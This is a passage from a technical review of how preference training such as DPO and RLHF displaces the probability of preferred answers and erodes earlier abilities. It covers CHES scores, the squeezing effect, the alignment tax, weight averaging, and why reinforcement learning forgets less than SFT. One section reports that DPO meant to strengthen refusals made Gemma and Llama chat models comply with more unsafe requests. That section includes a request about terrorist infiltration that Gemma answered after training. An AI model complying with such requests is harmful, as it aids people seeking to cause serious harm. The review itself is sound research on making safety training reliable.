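Razin and colleagues showed that DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers even when the answers are short and the dataset is small. Each of their prompts presents a statement, and the model answers with one token to say whether it agrees. They ran one epoch of SFT on the preferred answers, then DPO on a single prompt, and recorded the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

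| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of preferred reply | Gained, same meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | other forms of "no" | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | other forms of "no" | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | other forms of "sure" | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | other forms of "yes" | none notable |

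The largest fall, in the last row, did no harm because the model still agreed with the statement and only changed the capitalization or spacing of its "yes". Gemma's much smaller fall was more harmful because part of the lost probability went to the opposite answer.

Training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" can make it more likely to say "Yes". A language model turns the text so far into a vector, called a hidden embedding, and gives each token a higher logit the better that token's own vector matches the embedding. Training on this preference moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". The subtraction cancels whatever the two words have in common, including most of their negative meaning.

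For example, suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "No", (3, −1) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes", where the first coordinate represents negativity. "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). Adding half of that difference to the hidden embedding changes the logits by 0 for "No", −2.5 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". A model that started at 80% "No", 10% "Never" and 10% "Yes" ends at about 52%, 0.5% and 48%. The DPO loss still falls, because "No" is now 97 times as probable as "Never", up from 8 times.

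For longer answers, the hidden embeddings at every token matter too. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen answer's tokens and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected answer's, then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2.$$

This score has the same form as the expression that Jian and colleagues derived, but with the sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the probability of the chosen answer will fall. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data and requires no training.

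Experiments supported the prediction. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback pairs by CHES score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained Gemma-2B, Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1B on each group separately. Without exception, the higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen answers fell, while in the lowest-scoring groups that probability rose. Two simpler measures of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and a measure based only on the final hidden embeddings, failed to identify the harmful pairs.

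A longer rejected answer makes $H_w \cdot H_l$ larger, because nearly all hidden embeddings in current models point in broadly similar directions. High-scoring pairs therefore often have a short chosen answer and a long rejected one. A developer who uses DPO to teach brevity may be training on the kind of pairs that lower the likelihood of the brief answers.

### Training a model to refuse, and getting compliance

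In a more worrying experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe prompts, they sampled two answers from the model they were training. They marked a refusal as preferred over an answer that complied, and used a reward model to choose when both answers refused or both complied.

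After DPO, Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one request, asking how a terrorist organization could infiltrate a government agency, that Gemma refused before DPO and complied with afterward. The training did not reward helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between helpfulness and safety cannot explain the change.

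The cause was probably the "No" and "Never" problem on a larger scale. The models already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so a reward model preference for more accommodating refusals does not seem to explain the effect. Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs of two compliant answers.

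Filtering the data to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the damage, and refusal rates rose. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the rates fell again. Most of the remaining pairs contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. DPO also worked as intended on a separate dataset, in which people had labeled answers from various models as refusing or complying.

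These results come from small models and a dataset with an unusual number of near-duplicates, but similar conditions arise in ordinary training. A developer who has taught a trait through demonstrations and then samples pairs from the model to reinforce it will often get two answers that both show the trait.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, traced a different mechanism to the softmax function. A training step that only lowers the log-likelihood of one token reduces that token's logit and raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the most probable of those tokens gets the largest increase. The table shows one such step for a model with four possible next tokens, first on an improbable token and then on the most probable one.

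| Next token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 71% | 46% |
| B | 20% | 16% | 28% |
| C | 15% | 11% | 20% |
| D | 5% | 1% | 6% |

Pushing down D lowers its probability by less than four percentage points but raises A's by more than eleven. The rest of A's gain comes from B and C, although neither was marked as bad. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is strongest when the rejected token was already improbable and the model strongly favors one alternative. Pushing down A instead raises the probability of every other token.

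DPO pushes the chosen answer's probability up while pushing the rejected answer's down. If the two answers differed in a single token at the same point in the text, these pushes would cancel for the logits of all tokens except those two. But once the answers diverge, their later tokens follow different texts, and nothing offsets the downward push at those positions. That push also affects other answers because they depend on the same weights.

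This is most likely to happen with off-policy data, because the model in training probably gave the rejected answer little probability to begin with.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference examples and tracked the probability of many kinds of answer to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers, rephrasings of both, and unrelated sentences all lost probability. The most probable token at each position gained probability instead. The log-probability of those tokens, summed along the text of the chosen answer, rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs. SFT had raised the log-likelihood of the chosen answers only from −130 to −90.

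If the displacement were harmless, and the model had only moved probability to other wordings of the same content, ChatGPT's rephrasings of the chosen answers should have gained some of the lost probability. Instead, they lost probability faster than the chosen answers did, although more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected answers. This is evidence against harmless displacement but doesn't rule it out, because the model may have shifted probability to wordings the researchers didn't track, and eight epochs is a long run for DPO.

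The probability of preferred answers also falls more steeply when a model has had more SFT before DPO, which fits the argument about reward training in general. A developer who trains longer on demonstrations to establish a character more firmly should therefore expect the likelihood of those demonstrations to drop further during DPO.

### Where the probability goes

Jian and colleagues found the same shift in probability toward a model's most probable answer in a small arithmetic test. They sampled 500 answers to $11 \times 12$ from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and built a preference dataset from five correct and five incorrect ones, excluding the model's most probable answer. DPO raised the probability of the correct answers and lowered that of the incorrect ones, but it also raised the probability of the excluded answer. If that answer is a mistake the model learned during SFT, preference training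 can reinforce it even though it never appears in the preference data.

Cho and colleagues added up the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers while training a Qwen model of the same size for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. The total declined steadily, and they conclude that probability moved to answers outside the data. That is true, but we can infer little about quality from it. Two exact texts of realistic length hold almost none of the probability before or after training, so almost everything a model writes lies outside its preference data anyway.

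A sharp drop in the probability of a whole answer may also come from very few of its tokens. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a significant part of displacement comes from outlier tokens whose probability collapses. An answer could lose most of its likelihood because one phrase, perhaps a stock opening or a warning, has become improbable, and the total for the whole answer wouldn't show which phrase it was.

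*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen answers. The argument assumes an exact match between model and data, as does the general result about reward training. The lowest-scoring pairs in the CHES experiment are a counterexample.

### Chosen answers and demonstrations

A fall in the likelihood of chosen answers bears directly on the erosion of demonstrations only when the chosen answers are the demonstrations. SFT trained the model on the same answers that DPO later treated as chosen in the experiments on one-word replies, in Ren and Sutherland's work, and in Cho and colleagues' comparison of DPO with its variants.

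The refusal experiment, by contrast, started from finished chat models and used their own samples. It therefore measured the loss of a behavior that earlier training had instilled, and the likelihood of its chosen answers is not evidence about the original demonstrations. Kim and colleagues' online training started from the Tülu 3 SFT model and used preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Of the studies covered so far, the one by Fernando and colleagues comes closest to the usual practice of using separate datasets.

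A developer with separate datasets can easily measure the likelihood of both the chosen answers and the demonstrations. Standard DPO logs include the likelihood of the chosen answers, but measuring it for the demonstrations takes an extra evaluation.

### When lower likelihood accompanies better answers

Many successful chat models were trained with DPO, and Razin and colleagues themselves infer that displacement is often harmless for general instruction following. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) go further in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, arguing that keeping the probability of chosen answers high can make a model worse.

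In one study, researchers trained two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods at six settings each. A reward model compared the models' answers with those from GPT-3.5-Turbo and other chat models on 433 prompts. The best models usually gave the chosen answers a middling likelihood, and a curve that rises and then falls fitted the results about 25% better than a straight line. Large likelihood margins between chosen and rejected answers did not reliably help either, and models with excessive margins got worse after about 1,000 steps of DPO.

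Shi and colleagues suggest that a slightly lower likelihood of the chosen answers lets a model vary its wording and generalize better. But models that kept those answers more probable had better recall, scoring higher on two sets of factual questions. A developer may therefore have to choose between recall and the judge's overall approval.

This is good evidence that displacement need not harm a model, which undercuts the assumption behind many proposed fixes. It doesn't show that the fall in likelihood caused the improvement, because the settings that lower likelihood also change other aspects of training. The evaluation also relied on a reward model, which measured what preference training is meant to improve. Its scores would not necessarily reflect whether a model had stopped hedging or had begun to comply with a few more unsafe requests.

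Two warning signs may help to tell when training has lowered the probability of preferred answers too far. Shi and colleagues tracked how evenly probability was spread over the ten most likely next tokens. With DPO, the spread widened at first, as the tokens of the chosen answer lost their lead over reasonable alternatives. It later narrowed, which suggests that other tokens had overtaken them, and the win rate often began to fall at about the same time. With hinge loss, another method, the spread kept widening but the top ten tokens together lost probability, so the model more often wrote something random, such as a word from the wrong language.

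More recent work has tended to classify training runs by how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers change. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes runs in which both probabilities rise, both fall, or only the rejected answer's falls. It also gives a condition for the third outcome that developers can test during training. This test identifies displacement early, but someone still has to sample new answers and judge them for the trait in question to find out whether a given case is harmless.

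### Changing the loss

The most direct remedy is to add an SFT term, so that training also raises the log-likelihood of the chosen answers. Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron were both trained with one. Its weight is hard to choose. Cho and colleagues calculate that at common settings ($\beta = 0.1$ and a weight of 1), the SFT term pushes the chosen answer up at least ten times as hard as the DPO term. The imbalance grows during training, because DPO's push weakens as the margin between chosen and rejected answers widens. When they trained for a long time on a small dataset, the chosen answers' probability approached 100% and the model moved far from its reference model.

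DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen answer is less probable than under the reference model. In the example at the start of this section, a penalty weight of 5 would make the loss rise to 0.75 when both answers become less probable, instead of dropping to 0.585. The penalty vanishes once the chosen answer returns to its original probability, so the method does little to raise that probability further.

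Cho and colleagues' own method, Bounded-DPO, limits how much the loss can be reduced by lowering the rejected answer's probability. It replaces that probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and original values. The mixture can't approach zero, however improbable the rejected answer becomes. If the two values are weighted equally, the same fall in both answers' probabilities would raise the loss slightly, to 0.696.

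The experiments compared the methods on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The models were the Qwen2.5 versions with 0.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 23.03 | not reported | not reported |
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
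| DPO with SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO scored highest each time, but the margins were small and each setting had only one training run. DPO-Positive did slightly worse than plain DPO on the larger model, and DPO with an added SFT term did slightly worse on mathematics. Plain DPO still improved on SFT by more than two points, so the displacement did not cancel its benefit.

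DPO-Shift keeps the ordinary loss but multiplies the rejected answer's score by a factor below 1, which weakens the push to lower that answer's probability. Yang and colleagues prove that this involves a trade-off. On a Llama-3-8B model after SFT, weakening the push would raise the chosen answer's probability in 71.4% of UltraFeedback test pairs, but in 81.7% it would make the model less able to separate the chosen answer from the rejected one. They therefore recommend a factor close to 1. With suitable settings, their models beat DPO models on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, and in direct comparisons.

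The trade-off matters because lowering the probability of rejected answers seems useful. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separated the effect of lowering rejected answers from that of raising preferred ones, and found that the lowering shaped behavior on unfamiliar prompts later in training. This may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than SFT.

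Several 2026 methods try to keep the likelihood of the chosen answer steady and mostly change that of the rejected one. The regularization in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* keeps the likelihood of chosen answers roughly constant under DPO. *ACPO* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that work with images. Under plain DPO, the score of chosen answers in those models declined markedly after step 1,000.

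All of these methods protect the chosen answers. If the demonstrations are a separate dataset, an SFT term on the chosen answers does nothing specific to preserve what the demonstrations taught. A developer would have to include the demonstrations themselves in the training, as in the joint training that Fernando and colleagues tested.

### Changing the data

In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering pairs by CHES score raised the rates more. The filter discarded at least 85% of the pairs, which is practical only if preference data are plentiful. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) keeps difficult pairs and uses them for SFT. On Llama-3-8B with UltraFeedback, its method, MixDPO, outperformed DPO with an SFT term and another modified loss.

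Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones before DPO begins. This makes the rejected answers more probable, which weakens the squeezing effect when DPO pushes them down. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons with one that had ordinary SFT. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude, though the advantage shrank by the sixth epoch. The method suits data in which the rejected answers are just lower in quality. If they show dishonesty or flattery, the developer would be training the model to imitate that behavior and hoping that DPO later removes all of it.

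On-policy pairs achieve something similar without that risk, because a model usually already gives its own samples a fair amount of probability. Kim and colleagues tested a partial version, replacing the chosen answers in UltraFeedback with the model's own samples that a reward model scored highest. After two rounds, the resulting model won 58.6% of comparisons against a model trained on the original pairs. They did not report whether displacement had decreased.

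On-policy data do not solve the problem of similar answers and may make it worse. The pairs that cut Llama's refusal rate by more than half were all on-policy, and they were harmful because the two answers in each pair were nearly the same. Sampling more answers to each prompt would help, because a developer could then pair a clear example of the intended behavior with a clear failure and drop the prompts that produce only one or the other.

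## What happens to abilities: the alignment tax and forgetting

Preference training can weaken abilities that nobody meant to change, such as translating or answering questions about a passage. Many of these abilities come from pretraining, while others, such as keeping to a requested format or holding a conversation, come largely from demonstrations. Most experiments test the pretrained abilities, but a model could keep all of those and still lose much of what demonstrations taught it.

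### The tax on InstructGPT

The best-known early measurements of the alignment tax come from InstructGPT, OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 from 2022. The table gives scores for the largest version (175 billion parameters) with a few solved examples in each prompt. PPO-ptx is RLHF with pretraining text mixed in.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
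| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC (questions in dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On the first four tests, the RLHF model scored 8 to 14 points below the SFT model. SFT had lowered scores by at most 5 points and had raised two of them, so most of the alignment tax arose at the preference stage. The comparison is approximate because RLHF started from a different SFT model, which was trained for fewer passes over the demonstrations and on some pretraining text.

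Nearly all of this was a loss of pretrained ability, since GPT-3 could already do these tasks. QuAC is a partial exception because SFT had added 3.4 points there. The RLHF model lost those points and 9.4 more.

Without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score falls from 27.5 to 15.8 at the SFT stage. This loss disappears when the prompt includes examples, so the SFT model could evidently still read the passages but perhaps no longer gave answers in the form the scoring expected. The RLHF model's deficit remained even with examples, so format is less likely to explain it.

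The term "alignment tax" covers only the losses, but the same training also improved some scores. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 27% after SFT to 75% after RLHF.

PPO-ptx adds the log-likelihood of pretraining text to the RLHF objective, with a weight of 27.8. It recovered most of the losses and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, although the TruthfulQA figure slipped to 69%. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. When OpenAI raised $\beta$ to 100 times its default on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, reward fell considerably, and scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still didn't recover. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to the RLHF prompts, few of which resemble these tests, while pretraining text is far more varied. Even with PPO-ptx, the small model's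 scores on both reading tests fell slightly below GPT-3's when OpenAI doubled the length of training.

PPO-ptx continues training on pretraining text but not on the demonstrations, so it doesn't directly affect what the model learned from SFT. The equivalent for demonstrations would be to keep training on them too, as in joint training on demonstrations and preferences.

### Averaging the weights

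In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) measured the tax from the SFT model onward, which isolates the preference stage. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations. They then applied a simple form of RLHF. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and trained on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its common sense improved at first and then declined.

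The best remedy needed no further training of the model. If $\theta_{\text{SFT}}$ and $\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$ are the weights before and after RLHF, the averaged model has the weights

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{SFT}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}.$$

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and keeping the output probabilities close to the SFT model's. All of these methods reduced the tax but also lowered the reward, and averaging gave the best trade-off at nearly every setting. It also beat a stronger KL penalty in a separate test with PPO. Replaying pretraining text did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation, even with four times as much replayed text as RLHF data. That was only about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so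 the replayed text may have barely exercised some abilities.

Their explanation is that two models trained for different purposes rely on partly different clues, and an average of the two can use both sets. Averaging should help most in the network's lower layers, which handle basics such as word meaning that translation and conversation both need. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, reward and test scores both improved. They therefore developed a version with a separate averaging ratio for each third of the network and tried it on Zephyr-7B-β, a public model trained with DPO. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3%, its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. These gains are small, and without the SFT model's scores we can't tell how much of the alignment tax remained.

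They recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2. At that setting, their formula takes only a fifth of the weights' values from the RLHF model, so it is surprising that they saw no loss of reward. A developer would do better to test several ratios than to copy this one.

Averaging should also restore some of what demonstrations taught, because one of the two models is the SFT model. This is a guess, since the tests covered only pretrained abilities. Averaging would also restore the SFT model's faults.

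Later evidence on averaging is less favorable. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, averaged three 7-billion-parameter models with the checkpoints they had started from. Even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder worse and OpenThinker3 severely worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. These models had been trained at length on code or reasoning, not with preference optimization, and the researchers suspect that the weights had moved too far apart to average well. The two results are therefore compatible, and averaging may work mainly after short or gentle training.

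### Counting losses question by question

An average score can hide forgetting, because a model that forgets one fact and learns another keeps the same score. Harmon and colleagues therefore checked each question separately and counted those that a model answered correctly before a training stage and incorrectly after it. They also subtracted an estimate of how many such changes would happen by luck. If $a$ is the accuracy before training, $b$ the accuracy after it and $k$ the number of options per question, the estimate is

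$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-b).$$

The fraction is the share of questions the model got right by guessing, assuming it guesses evenly among the options whenever it doesn't know the answer. Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option test both before and after training, but 10% of the questions went from right to wrong and another 10% from wrong to right. Luck explains an estimated $(0.2/3)\times 0.2$, or 1.3 percentage points, of the 10% that went from right to wrong, which leaves 8.7% as forgetting.

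This correction is probably too small. It treats a lucky guess before training as unrelated to an error on the same question afterward, but a model will tend to guess at the same questions both times. If it guessed at exactly the same ones in this example, luck alone would turn 5% of the answers from right to wrong. The measure is therefore more likely to overstate forgetting than understate it.

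Even so, the study found fairly little forgetting across almost 30 combinations of model and training, tested on 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning, which here means the whole step from a base model to its released chat version, caused low to moderate forgetting, with the worst losses in questions about culture and general knowledge. Mathematics improved considerably. Forgetting was milder in larger models. Reasoning training that started from a base model caused a similar amount of forgetting but produced larger gains.

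These results count against the idea that every additional training stage steadily erodes what a model learned in pretraining. They don't isolate the effect of preference optimization, because chat versions of models such as Llama 3.1 have been through both SFT and preference training.

### Why reinforcement learning can forget less than SFT

Two groups compared SFT with reinforcement learning, using a right-or-wrong reward, as ways to teach a new task to models already trained as assistants. Both found that reinforcement learning damaged other abilities less. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained models on following precise instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), or Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a target number. A larger Llama model wrote the answers for SFT. The researchers then measured the average fall in accuracy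 on tasks the models had not been trained on, including two safety tests.

| Model and new task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | RL: gain | RL: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
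| Qwen-2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

All figures are percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement. SFT improved IFEval scores more than reinforcement learning did, so those rows don't compare the methods at equal gains. A lower learning rate reduced SFT's damage but also kept it from reaching the same performance on the new task.

To account for unequal gains, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained dozens of models at different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, reinforcement learning kept earlier abilities almost unchanged as the new skill improved, while SFT eroded them, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model showed the same difference.

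They propose that on-policy training favors solutions close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time and gives three different correct answers 40%, 9% and 1% of the time. On-policy training with a right-or-wrong reward can only reinforce answers the model already gives. In the ideal case, it removes the wrong answer and scales up the correct ones in proportion, to 80%, 18% and 2%. The resulting model has the smallest KL divergence from the starting model of any that is always correct, at 0.69 nats. SFT on demonstrations that always give the 1% answer would also make the model always correct, but with a divergence of 4.61 nats.

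Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning reaches the closest correct solution, but their proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't strictly satisfy, so the theorem explains a tendency without guaranteeing the result. Several experiments test the explanation more directly.

One experiment used a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The researchers then trained it to tell odd digits from even ones, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. When they used SFT on the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning itself. Both results suggest that forgetting depends more on the training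 answers than on the algorithm.

Another experiment, on the chemistry questions, separated the effect of on-policy data from the effect of learning from bad examples. Reinforcement learning caused little forgetting even when it used only the model's own correct answers. SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model, used a fixed set of good and bad answers and caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

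Chen and colleagues ruled out two more explanations. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Models trained with REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, usually forgot roughly as little as those trained with the standard one, though they learned less.

They also found that the answers must be resampled as the model trains. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still did serious damage. Llama-3.2-1B, trained this way on MMLU, lost 34.6 points on other tasks. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data largely prevented the damage in Qwen models, and it takes less computation than sampling at every step.

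The role of KL divergence is less certain. Divergence measured on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network ($R^2 = 0.96$), but only 71% in language models ($R^2 = 0.71$). Lambert quotes the 0.96 without noting that it comes from the small network. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting across their runs. When Qwen-2.5-1.5B trained on MMLU with its own answers, the divergence was 3.0 and scores on other tasks fell by 14.0 points. With another model's answers, the divergence was 9.2, but scores fell by only 11.9 points. The evidence that on-policy data reduces forgetting is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so by keeping KL divergence low.

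### Why RLHF still paid a tax

On-policy sampling alone did not prevent InstructGPT from losing abilities. PPO trains on answers from the current model, yet the RLHF version lost 8 to 14 points on four tests. Lin and colleagues' RLHF method sampled new answers in every round, and their model also lost abilities.

The type of reward may explain the difference. With a right-or-wrong reward, a correct answer already earns the full score, so there is little to gain from changing a model that already answers correctly. A reward model gives graded scores, and some other answer nearly always scores slightly higher. Without a KL penalty, a model maximizes its reward by giving only the top-scoring answer, however rarely the starting model gave it. The tendency to stay close to the starting model depends on many answers being equally good, and learned rewards seldom produce exact ties.

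In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning preserved old behavior when the new target was fairly close to something the model already did, but the model began to lose that behavior as the target moved further away. Preference training toward a very different manner could cause similar forgetting.

The studies also address different questions. *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing* show that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT on the same new task. That is a relative result, and neither paper used a reward learned from preferences, so they are not evidence that RLHF is harmless to a model that has just finished SFT.

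### Whether offline DPO shares the advantage

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so the argument from on-policy sampling doesn't apply to it. The SimPO result suggests that offline preference training may cause as much forgetting as SFT. But that result covers one method on one task, with the bad answers taken from another model, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test DPO. Unlike SimPO, DPO has a reference model, which might limit the drift, although its loss doesn't directly constrain answers outside the pairs.

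Lin and colleagues report that DPO caused less alignment tax than the other RLHF methods they tried, and they cite an earlier study that found the same. These results don't contradict the SimPO experiment, which compared SimPO with reinforcement learning on checkable answers rather than with other ways of learning from preferences.

On-policy pairs might give DPO some of the protection, but the findings on fresh answers suggest that the pairs would have to be resampled during training. Pairs sampled once before training resemble the self-generated SFT data that failed to prevent forgetting. A developer with enough compute should probably sample new pairs from the latest checkpoint every round. None of these studies tried this with DPO, which may need fresh pairs less often because a typical run changes the model only modestly.

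### Answers lost during reinforcement learning

A model can also forget within a single stage. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, followed individual problems while models trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of puzzles, mathematics or programming tasks. For each problem, they compared the best success rate a model reached during training with its rate at the end. The average gap is the unrecovered loss.

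On mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base's gains at each problem's best point averaged 28.2 percentage points. The model had lost 17.5 of those points by the end, so accuracy rose by only 10.7 points.

The problems stayed the same throughout, so no new task displaced the old ones, but the model's answers changed, and so did the problems it could learn from. This kind of training gets no signal from a problem when the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. To test whether the changing data caused forgetting, Shen and colleagues saved the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT, either in their original order or shuffled. The original order caused more unrecovered loss in all six settings. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming, the loss was 12.4 points and final accuracy was 53.2% in the original order, compared with 4.3 points and 57.0% after shuffling.

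Shuffling is impossible during real training because later answers don't exist yet, so the researchers used replay as a practical substitute. They stored successful answers as they appeared and added a small SFT term on them, favoring problems that the model rarely solved.

| Model and task | Final accuracy (%), RL | Final accuracy (%), with replay | Unrecovered loss, RL | Unrecovered loss, with replay |
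|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 34.4 | 41.3 | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, mathematics | 19.7 | 19.9 | 7.7 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, programming | 60.5 | 59.6 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, letter-arithmetic puzzles | 31.8 | 58.6 | 0.2 | 1.7 |

Replay helped most on the puzzles, where ordinary training had stalled within 150 steps. Once the model forgot how to solve a problem, it stopped producing correct answers to it, so training had nothing left to reinforce. The model's unrecovered loss was low mainly because it had learned so little. On other tasks, replay sometimes reduced the gains along with the losses, and on programming with Llama it slightly lowered final accuracy.

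A KL penalty protected abilities less reliably than replay. It can preserve only what the reference model could already do, and it limits useful changes. On mathematics, it gave smaller gains and more forgetting than replay at the same learning rate. But on programming, where the base model could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, it preserved most of that ability.

The rewards in these experiments came from automatic checks, so the results are weak evidence of how much a model forgets during preference training. The same cause could operate in RLHF, which also trains on answers that change along with the model. But a reward model gives different scores to answers in almost every group, so problems would rarely stop providing a signal altogether. That may not be enough to prevent forgetting, which persisted in the SFT experiments even when the researchers kept problems that the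 model always solved.

### Abilities that came from the demonstrations

Some of these experiments do test abilities that earlier post-training had taught. Chen and colleagues started from finished assistants and measured how they did afterward on AlpacaEval, which tests general conversation by comparing a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Win rate (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Llama-3.1-8B, RL | Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | Qwen-2.5-7B, RL |
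|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new training | 41.6 | 41.6 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
| After IFEval | 23.5 | 43.1 | 22.5 | 35.2 |
| After MMLU | 11.6 | 41.2 | 19.9 | 36.0 |
| After Countdown | 0.0 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 34.6 |

SFT on number puzzles left both models almost unable to win a comparison, while reinforcement learning on the same puzzles didn't lower Llama's score and lowered Qwen's by about two points. The models had learned to converse from both demonstrations and preferences, so the experiment can't separate the loss of one from the loss of the other. It does show that a narrow round of SFT can damage earlier post-training far more than reinforcement learning on the same task does.

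Harmon and colleagues saw a milder version of this in models trained heavily on code. Much of the apparent forgetting came from weaker instruction following, such as giving a number when the question asked for an option's letter, or burying the answer in a Python program. The knowledge may have been intact, but the models had lost a habit of the kind that demonstrations teach.

For a developer, the type of later training therefore matters as much as the number of stages. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks seems fairly safe for abilities taught by demonstrations, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Later SFT on another model's answers looks much riskier, especially if the data are narrow. The risk from preference optimization is harder to judge, because the studies that measured its alignment tax tested reading, translation and common sense, and the studies that tested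 conversation didn't use preference optimization.

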